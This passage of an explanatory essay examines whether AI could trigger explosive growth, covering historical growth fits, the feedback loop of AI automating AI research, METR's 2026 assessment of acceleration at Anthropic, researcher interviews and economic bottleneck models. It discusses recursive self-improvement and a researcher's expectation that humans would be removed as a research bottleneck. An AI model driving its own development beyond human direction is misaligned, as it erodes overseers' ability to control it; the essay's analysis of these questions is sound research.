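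He thinks the stability is the greater puzzle. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Economists can easily explain acceleration, because ideas can be shared freely and so doubling every input, including technology, more than doubles output. Standard models produce constant growth only when economists assume it. Jones attributes constant growth to population growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, and income per person grew no more slowly. A rising share of people in research may have made up the difference, as the growing effort behind Moore's law suggests, but that share cannot rise forever.

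Roodman does not expect infinite output. If his model includes natural resources that growth can use up, explosive growth can turn into collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable over the long run than two centuries of steady growth make it look, and that AI is the most plausible cause of a great increase in output.

### The ancient figures

All these fits depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* that the ancient figures are too unreliable to support such fits. Kremer's table has 50 million people in 1000 BC, 170 million in year 1 and 265 million in AD 1000. Changing only the year 1 figure shows how serious the problem is. The middle row below gives the population in year 1 that would make growth equally fast in both millennia, and the bottom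 row halves the published figure.

| Population in year 1 | Annual growth, 1000 BC to year 1 | Annual growth, year 1 to AD 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (published) | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| 115 million | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 85 million | 0.05% | 0.11% |

If the published population estimate is correct, growth slowed by nearly two thirds while the population was larger than ever, which is evidence against a smooth acceleration. If the true figure was a third lower, growth was exponential for two thousand years. If it was half the published estimate, growth accelerated as Kremer's theory predicts. Historians cannot confidently rule out an error of that size, because most of the world took no census at the time.

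Estimates of early economic output are no more reliable. The economic historian Brad De Long derived them largely from population, by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income per person. Hanson used De Long's series, which used Kremer's population figures back to 10,000 BC. Hanson's and Kremer's findings of acceleration are therefore based partly on the same guesses.

Kremer has a partial answer. He points out that random errors tend to hide his result. If a scholar's estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. He also notes that very early growth rates must have been close to zero, because even a tenfold error in a Stone Age population estimate is spread over hundreds of thousands of years. This defends the claim that growth was once extremely slow and later became much faster, but it doesn't show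 whether growth sped up along a single curve or in a few jumps.

Roodman seems to agree that the data are poor. A comment under Garfinkel's essay, evidently his, says they are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate. The comment still defends his approach, arguing that a model that specifies how chance works can at least turn out to be improbable. If a model is only a curve and any departure from it counts as error, it says, every model can be made to fit, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline.

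### One curve, a few jumps, or neither

Population growth has accelerated over most of human history. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.07 percent between year 1 and 1600, and by 2 percent in the 1960s. That is a rise of more than two thousandfold, too large for any plausible correction to the ancient numbers to remove. But the acceleration stopped about half a century ago. Growth has since fallen to about 1 percent a year, and even in the United Nations' high projection it falls to 0.7 percent by 2100.

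If history followed one accelerating curve, rapid growth would be normal, and a forecaster could predict the date of the explosion without knowing its cause. The fits described here give dates of 2004, 2026, 2030 and 2047. Two of those dates have passed, and the others require growth to return soon to a path it left decades ago. A single curve still summarizes the very long run fairly well, but it is no longer a reliable way to predict the near future.

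If history is a few separate jumps rather than one curve, the steady growth of recent decades would not show that another jump is unlikely. Growth was also fairly steady before industry, and the next growth mode could begin in a sector too small to affect the totals. Hanson suggests looking for processes that already grow unusually fast. Scientific journals, for example, were doubling every 15 years from about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He warns that such processes almost always slow down as they reach the limits of the economy around them, so a fast-growing industry is only a candidate for the next mode. Jumps describe the evidence somewhat better than one curve does, mainly because the Industrial Revolution is well documented and growth has been fairly stable since. But only that jump lies in a period with good figures, and one well-measured jump is not enough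 to predict how often jumps come or how large the next will be.

The record therefore supports neither forecast. It is more useful as evidence about the mechanism behind growth. Kremer's loop ran while extra output led to extra people, and it stalled when richer parents had fewer children. Davidson points out that models in which ideas get harder to find therefore fit both parts of the record. They produce super-exponential growth when output raises population, and they give no reason to expect growth to have risen since 1880, as that link weakened.

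AI could restore the link, because a company can turn revenue into more computing power without waiting for the population to grow. Li and colleagues write that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. Whether such growth happens depends on how much research AI systems can do and how quickly the remaining problems get harder, and estimates of ancient populations contain no information about either.

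## Whether AI research has begun to feed on itself

AI companies now use their own systems for much of the work of building the next ones. This loop would become self-sustaining only if each generation of systems added so much to research that progress would keep speeding up even without the companies hiring more people or buying more chips. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues described how this could happen and reviewed the evidence on what might prevent it. Three of the 22 authors work for OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research.

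### The software loop

The loop has two steps. AI systems enlarge the research workforce, because they work fast and a company can run many copies of them. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

Chan and colleagues estimate how big this workforce could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. If that is one researcher's daily output, the chips could support 20 million artificial researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The leading companies now employ thousands of people. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than today's. They also measure hours of work rather than good ideas,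 so their estimate is open to Tadepalli's objection that a crowd of students cannot replace one outstanding researcher.

AI could improve hardware or software, but improving software is faster because it requires no new factories. Better software, including training data and methods as well as code, runs on chips a company already owns, so the company can use the improved system for research almost immediately.

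Engineers have long used computers to design better computers without causing an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think AI could be different because it could do a larger share of the work. A better chip-design tool speeds up only one part of an engineer's job. If AI did nearly all the tasks in AI research, each improvement in AI would speed up nearly all of the research.

### Estimating the returns to research

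Once AI does all the research, whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Thorstad's chip figures would give an r of about 5, since transistor counts doubled 21 times while effort doubled about four times. But those figures measure effort in money, which pays for equipment as well as people. In a software loop the equipment stays fixed, so the relevant r is lower.

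Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers in a field, and progress by the fall in computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research, as reported by Chan and colleagues, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1, at which progress would fade.

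Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates to calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They start from a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so the pace is ten times higher after about eight and a half doublings. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of r, keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months and setting β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, to 1.

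| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 123% | never; the pace halves in about 20 months |
| 1 | 100% | never |
| 1.2 | 87% | 31 months |
| 1.4 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 54% | 9 months |

The second of Ho and Whitfill's intervals contains all of these values, and the first contains all but the lowest, so the data are compatible with anything from a slowdown to a tenfold acceleration in nine months. The figure of a year and a half also assumes that r stays the same while software becomes more than 300 times as efficient, and that nothing else slows progress. In this equation, progress is ten times faster when nine tenths of the time to the mathematical singularity has passed. At r = 1.4, that is about two months before the equation gives infinity, and there is least reason to trust the equation near that point.

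Some known errors would make the estimates of r too high. Companies were adding computing power quickly during the years the data cover, and some gains that look like better software may have depended on that added power. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Fewer such gains would be available with a fixed stock of chips.

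Other errors would make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, and the possibility that one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Counting authors could bias the estimates in either direction, depending on how broadly the field is defined.

Chan and colleagues also point out that the size of an artificial workforce depends on how efficiently a system uses compute when it runs, while Ho and Whitfill's estimates concern efficiency in training. Nobody knows whether research effort brings similar returns for both. The estimates show that falling research productivity doesn't automatically stop the loop, but they aren't good enough to predict a date.

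### Four frictions

r is supposed to account for diminishing returns, so the argument that they won't stop the acceleration is only as good as the estimates of r. Millions of researchers might have trouble dividing up the work, because some problems have to be solved in order. Economists have tested the underlying equation on research that grew by a few percent a year, which is a poor guide to a workforce that grows a hundredfold in months.

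Computing power could be a harder limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If a discovery makes training twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the old size on the same chips. But it can also train a leading model that would previously have needed twice the computing power. If experiments are informative only when they keep up with the size of the leading models, the company can run no more useful experiments than before. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

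It is unclear whether experiments have to be large. Small ones may miss what works at the largest scale, but researchers already make useful predictions about large models from very small ones, and artificial researchers might find better ways to do this. Computing power looks like the most serious of the four frictions, because it is the only one where the existing data, on one reasonable assumption, rule out the software loop.

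Chan and colleagues also discuss a shortage of training data, since the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers partly avoid the problem by having a model learn from its own successful attempts. This method suits AI research because an agent can change a program and quickly test whether it runs better. It is less suited to biology, where experiments on living things are slow and expensive.

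Thorstad stresses the bottleneck created by tasks that are hard to automate. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson and three economists modelled an economy in which AI automates research on both software and hardware. They found that growth could still become explosive if automation spread fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's result on the shrinking human share. But this is only a theoretical possibility. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest. There is one small piece of evidence from GPT-6, a model OpenAI released in 2026, which fails some debugging tasks drawn from the company's own research, though experienced staff can finish them in hours or days.

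The last source of delay is the length of training runs. If research moved at ten times today's pace, the field would advance during a three-month run by as much as it now does in about two and a half years. The model would be badly out of date before it was finished unless developers found a way round the wait. Such delays rule out infinite growth, but growth could still be very fast.

### What METR found at Anthropic

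Historical estimates of r describe research done by people. Finding out what happens when AI does a large part of it requires looking inside the companies. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, examined Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

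Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The judgment applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. The published evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
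|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption gives the range from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the wider range is the better guide to what the benchmarks can establish. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than those of other companies.

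METR was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, that guess implies that other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

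Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and one member of its team had declined a job offer from the company.

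Outsiders can therefore partly check the claim of a speed-up, but they have to take the 80 percent largely on trust. METR seems to have done more than repeat what Anthropic wanted the public to hear. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

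### How much of the work AI does

The companies mostly measure how much work AI does, which is easier than measuring progress. AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026, according to company figures quoted by Chan and colleagues. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes this as the share that Claude, Anthropic's model, leads. Anthropic proposes three kinds of measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: this share, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. OpenAI has not given a percentage, but says that it uses AI in practically every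 part of the company and has agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models.

These shares are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If AI does 80 percent of the typing but engineers spend most of their day deciding what to build and checking the result, research may hardly accelerate. In its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the same figure and concluded that coding agents alone had at least doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with this conclusion, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That assumption is open to some doubt, because METR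 found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of a well-known benchmark.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them vary even more. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

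A twelvefold gain for individuals may be compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not work on the Anthropic project, explains how in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on chips as well as software. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power is still growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Discovering better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner.

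The match with the Slack polls is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on the assumed importance of labour. A threefold increase would need 27 times the labour if computing power mattered twice as much as labour in making discoveries, but only about five times if labour mattered twice as much as computing power. Still, the calculation explains how researchers can feel far faster while their company's models improve only twice as fast.

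Counting discoveries would avoid relying on code or self-reports. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tried this in METR's *Notes* in August 2026, using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for an effect of language models. Only the records on algorithms bear closely on whether AI research is feeding on itself, because a surge in new theorems, for example, need not improve the next AI system. Public records also leave out whatever companies keep secret, which probably includes their best training methods.

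### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of the speed-up at Anthropic. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research projects by itself. One professor said that at that last stage "the human will become the bottleneck", and companies would try to remove the humans. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed much less about what would follow. Academics were more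 sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were.

Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, ten expected companies to keep such models for themselves and four expected a public release. The ten mentioned the advantage over competitors and the shortage of computing power, since a company can either sell that power to customers or use it for its own research. The four pointed out that companies need revenue and investors.

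The sample was small and probably inclined to take the idea seriously. The interviewers invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers on self-improvement, workshops on related subjects or recommendations from earlier participants. They defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth, so someone who accepted the idea had not necessarily accepted growth faster than exponential. The interviews can't show whether companies and universities were divided because insiders know more or because people who believe in rapid progress go to work where they expect it to happen.

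### The argument in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the loop had become a public controversy under the name "recursive self-improvement". The computer scientist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, wrote that the abilities of current AI made it seem plausible for the first time, but that nobody had a clear framework for thinking about its likely outcomes. In September the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) put the sceptics' challenge into a title, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

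A loop below its threshold doesn't explode, so the absence of an explosion proves little. But believers could say this every year, and the argument carries weight only if they also say what they expect to see and by when. Some have done so. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects it by 2030.

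Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions both the idea and the motives behind it. He asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be, and he points out that METR's assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. His question about the self is a good one, because Anthropic improved as a company, with its staff, chips and models, and calling this an AI that improves itself assumes the point in dispute. But the loop in Chan and colleagues' paper requires only AI systems whose work leads to better AI systems, whoever owns or directs them, so it doesn't need a self.

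Salvaggio calls the assessment "commissioned by Anthropic", which is misleading if it suggests that Anthropic paid for it. Investors might well like to hear that a company's research is accelerating, and the redactions make it impossible to dismiss the worry that Anthropic wanted to exaggerate. But its public figure in August was lower than METR's, which is hard to explain if that was the aim.

Many people who use AI at work say this doesn't match their experience. Patel responds to a reader who uses AI every day and wrote, "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel concedes that current models lack basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less productive. He thinks it is totally wrong to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. Another reply is that outsiders see only part of what is happening. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards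 Potential RSI in 2027*, admits that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress before or after it. But he argues that this view fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

AI research may also differ from most office work in ways that make it easier for AI to speed up its own development. It is almost entirely digital, many of its results are easy to score, and AI companies have both the data and the motive to automate their own jobs first. METR could therefore be right about Anthropic even if the reader is right about ordinary work.

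The critics' oldest argument, that problems get harder faster than researchers get better, has weakened somewhat. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR's evidence on bottlenecks is among the material that Anthropic removed, so sceptics have little to examine. Critics also expect returns to diminish over many rounds of research, so one good year does not settle the argument.

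In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. When models get nearly every question right, a benchmark no longer measures how fast they are improving, which is becoming a problem for both sides of the debate.

### A one-off speed-up or a self-sustaining loop

AI could double the pace of research without starting a feedback loop. Suppose a company doubles its research staff every year, just enough to keep software improving at a steady rate as ideas get harder to find. Then a new AI tool makes everyone ten times as productive, but the tool never gets better. Progress speeds up at first, but the researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and the pace gradually falls back to the old rate.

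To keep progress at twice the old rate, the effective workforce would have to quadruple every year instead of doubling. Hiring provides one doubling, so AI's contribution would have to double every year to provide the other. Cotra argues from this that AI must already be adding more and more to Anthropic's research, since the faster pace has lasted for months. The argument is sound if the faster pace is real and lasting, but a few months is too short to rule out a temporary surge.

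AI can contribute more to its own development without the loop becoming self-sustaining, because AI systems also improve when companies hire more people and use more chips. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that AI could keep going without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Anthropic was hiring more people and using more computing power throughout the period METR studied. Chan and colleagues cite the same paper and conclude that the gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

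The reactor comparison shows why the doubling is ambiguous. A reactor with k = 0.5 doubles the neutrons that come in from outside, yet is far from critical. Anthropic's loop resembles that reactor if the doubled pace of progress is the right measure. If the right measure is Cotra's tenfold gain in labour, the loop resembles a reactor with k = 0.9, which needs only a small further improvement to become critical. No one has established which measure is better.

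The shape of the curve doesn't settle the question either. METR's main result compares one rate of improvement before October 2025 with a higher one afterwards, so it describes a single increase in the rate. The feedback loop that Chan and colleagues fear would keep increasing it. Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers adopted a new method, building models that reason step by step before answering. AI systems could do very little research then. More recently, Anthropic interviewed the staff involved in an unusually large jump in capability with its model Mythos Preview. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI, according to a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

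Only the companies have the figures needed to tell whether progress is accelerating because AI is speeding up AI research or because they are adding staff and chips faster. Chan and colleagues want to know how each company divides its research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. With several years of such figures, economists could estimate whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. Without them, the clearest public sign of a feedback loop would be a second acceleration as large as the first while companies were adding staff and chips no faster than before.

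## Whether faster AI would bring explosive economic growth

If AI begins to speed up AI research, the immediate result will be better AI systems. These will greatly raise economic output only if they do the work that limits production. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones on the earlier growth in computing power. The computer on a desk today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. The American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year, which less than triples output in half a century.

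Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30 percent, output would double every two years and eight months instead of every 23 years.

### When labour becomes a kind of capital

Owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, can reinvest their earnings in more capital. They cannot add workers in the same way, so extra machines eventually have too few people to run them. In a standard textbook model, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, while doubling both capital and labour doubles it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that labour is the only key input that reinvestment cannot increase.

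AI systems and robots that could do everything workers do would remove this limit, because a firm could build as much labour as it could afford. Output Y would then be proportional to capital K:

Y = BK

B is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a share d of the capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate sB − d. With fixed technology, this growth is exponential. Better technology raises B and therefore the growth rate.

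Output also pays for research, which raises B. Suppose each doubling of capital brings discoveries that raise B by only 10 percent. If we ignore wear, capital follows the equation for runaway growth with an exponent p of about 1.14, which gives singular growth. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without stopping this loop. The software loop needed returns to research above a threshold because the stock of chips was fixed, but this economy can keep making more. Davidson describes this loop as the old one between people and ideas, which falling birth rates broke, with AI systems in place of people.

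Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that almost all conventional growth models predict explosive growth once AI can replace workers, as long as the artificial workers are not prohibitively expensive to build and maintain. Growth depends heavily on that condition. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) assumes an economy that invests 20 percent of its output, has capital worth about two and a half years of output and loses 5 percent of that capital to wear each year. With those figures, the growth rate under full automation, sB − d, is 3 percent, so automation would not speed up growth until capital became more productive or people invested more. To reach 30 percent growth with the same investment rate, capital would have to produce its own value in output every seven months. If people invested half of all output, every 17 months would be enough. A copy of an AI system might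 produce its own value that quickly, but this would be much harder to achieve with a power station or a chip factory.

Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. He thought stagnation was plausible too, because slower population growth will mean fewer new researchers.

### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, considered AI that automates research as well as production, and discussed singularities in which growth has no upper bound. They also gave the main reason to doubt explosive growth, that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The idea comes from William Baumol's "cost disease", in which industries whose productivity grows slowly become relatively expensive, take a rising share of spending and slow the growth of the whole economy.

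Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic applies here too. If machines make nine tenths of the work instantaneous, all the work together gets done ten times faster, and further improvements to the machines add nothing. This limits how far output can rise, but not how quickly it can reach that limit. An economy that made the whole tenfold gain in a decade would grow by 26 percent a year until growth from this source ended.

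Removing the last human step from a process raises output per worker far more than removing the earlier ones. In an example from Nordhaus (2017), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, output per pilot doubles when a plane needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when the plane needs none.

Economists put the argument into a production function. Without the weights that make some tasks more important than others, Jones and Tonetti's version is

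Y = [∫ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that the economy performs, and the integral adds up all the tasks. Within a task, people and machines are interchangeable, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Between tasks, the elasticity of substitution, σ, plays the same part as in Tadepalli's model of research. If a task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the others, firms use σ percent more of it relative to them. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. A task performed in infinite quantity then adds zero to the integral, and the remaining tasks keep Y finite.

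Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of all costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of costs) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% of costs | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

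With σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 percent, and infinitely productive cognitive work would raise it by less than 20 percent. The second figure is too low as a forecast because it assumes that the people whose work disappears do nothing afterwards. Cognitive work is half of all paid labour in this example. If those workers moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, output would rise by about 48 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth, which would be extraordinary but still far short of explosive.

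The evidence for a low σ is fairly good. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These are upper limits for σ, because they include firms' ability to automate further tasks. The share of American business income that goes to computers also suggests a low σ. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, they would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

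All this evidence concerns machines that could do only some of the work. If machines could do every task, scarce human labor would no longer limit output, so a low σ would not keep growth at its old rate.

### More code, few more programs

Software development is a good place to look for weak links because AI has changed one of its steps so much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who used autocomplete made 40 percent more commits, or saved changes to code. The gain was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan, these developers started only 50 percent more projects and made only 30 percent more releases than developers without the tools.

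If coding became 2.8 times as fast, releases rose by 30 percent and nothing else changed, coding must have taken about 36 percent of the time spent on each release. By this rough calculation, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56 percent, because work such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it would still take time. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the value that Jones and Tonetti chose on other grounds.

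They also found moderately more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in total use. Better agents could remove some of the bottlenecks before release, but customers would still have the same amount of time to use the apps.

### How long weak links could delay an acceleration

Jones and Tonetti first used their production function to explain past growth. They estimate that since 1950 machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 and machines had only improved at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output that additional labour and capital do not explain.

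They then simulated an economy in which output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and research. One version continues the pattern of American business since 1950. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has.

| | Past pattern continues | Everything automates like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
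| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Date of infinite income | after 2100, if ever | shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In the first version, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth instead falls to half a percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. The two paths look the same for about 75 years, so decades of modest growth would not show which one the economy was on.

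The speed of automation matters as much as its final extent. In a middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1, where

Φ ≈ (b + x/(1−σ))/g

Here b is the rate at which people improve (0.5 percent a year), x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth of output (3 percent). With σ at 0.3, the threshold for x is 1.75 percent a year, just above the past pattern of 1.7 percent.

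No one can measure x precisely enough to tell whether the economy is above or below the threshold. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and estimate how many of them machines were doing at each date, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people in American business as a whole would almost vanish. Even just below the threshold, growth in the model eventually reaches 19 percent a year. The simulations give a reason to expect a slow acceleration, but they don't rule out explosive growth.

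Critics think even the faster version is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the disagreement largely to economists' belief that weak links are serious constraints. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly machines will take over the remaining human tasks. If they took over 20 percent of those tasks every year, about half would be gone in three years. The computer industry's record does not rule this out, since no earlier machine could learn so many kinds of work, but nobody has seen a whole economy automate at anything like that pace.

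### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, asked what economic statistics should look like if a singularity were coming. In his model, growth rises without limit only if firms can easily substitute information capital, such as computers and software, for other inputs, meaning that the elasticity of substitution is above 1. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed workforce and capital whose productivity rose by 10 percent a year, growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also soared, even though capital took nearly all of the income.

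He derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015. He counted growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity, a lower threshold than Davidson's.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | No timely estimates |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | Failed | Faster than in the 2010s, close to the long-run average |
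| Capital's share of income is rising | Passed, but about 100 years away | Still rising |
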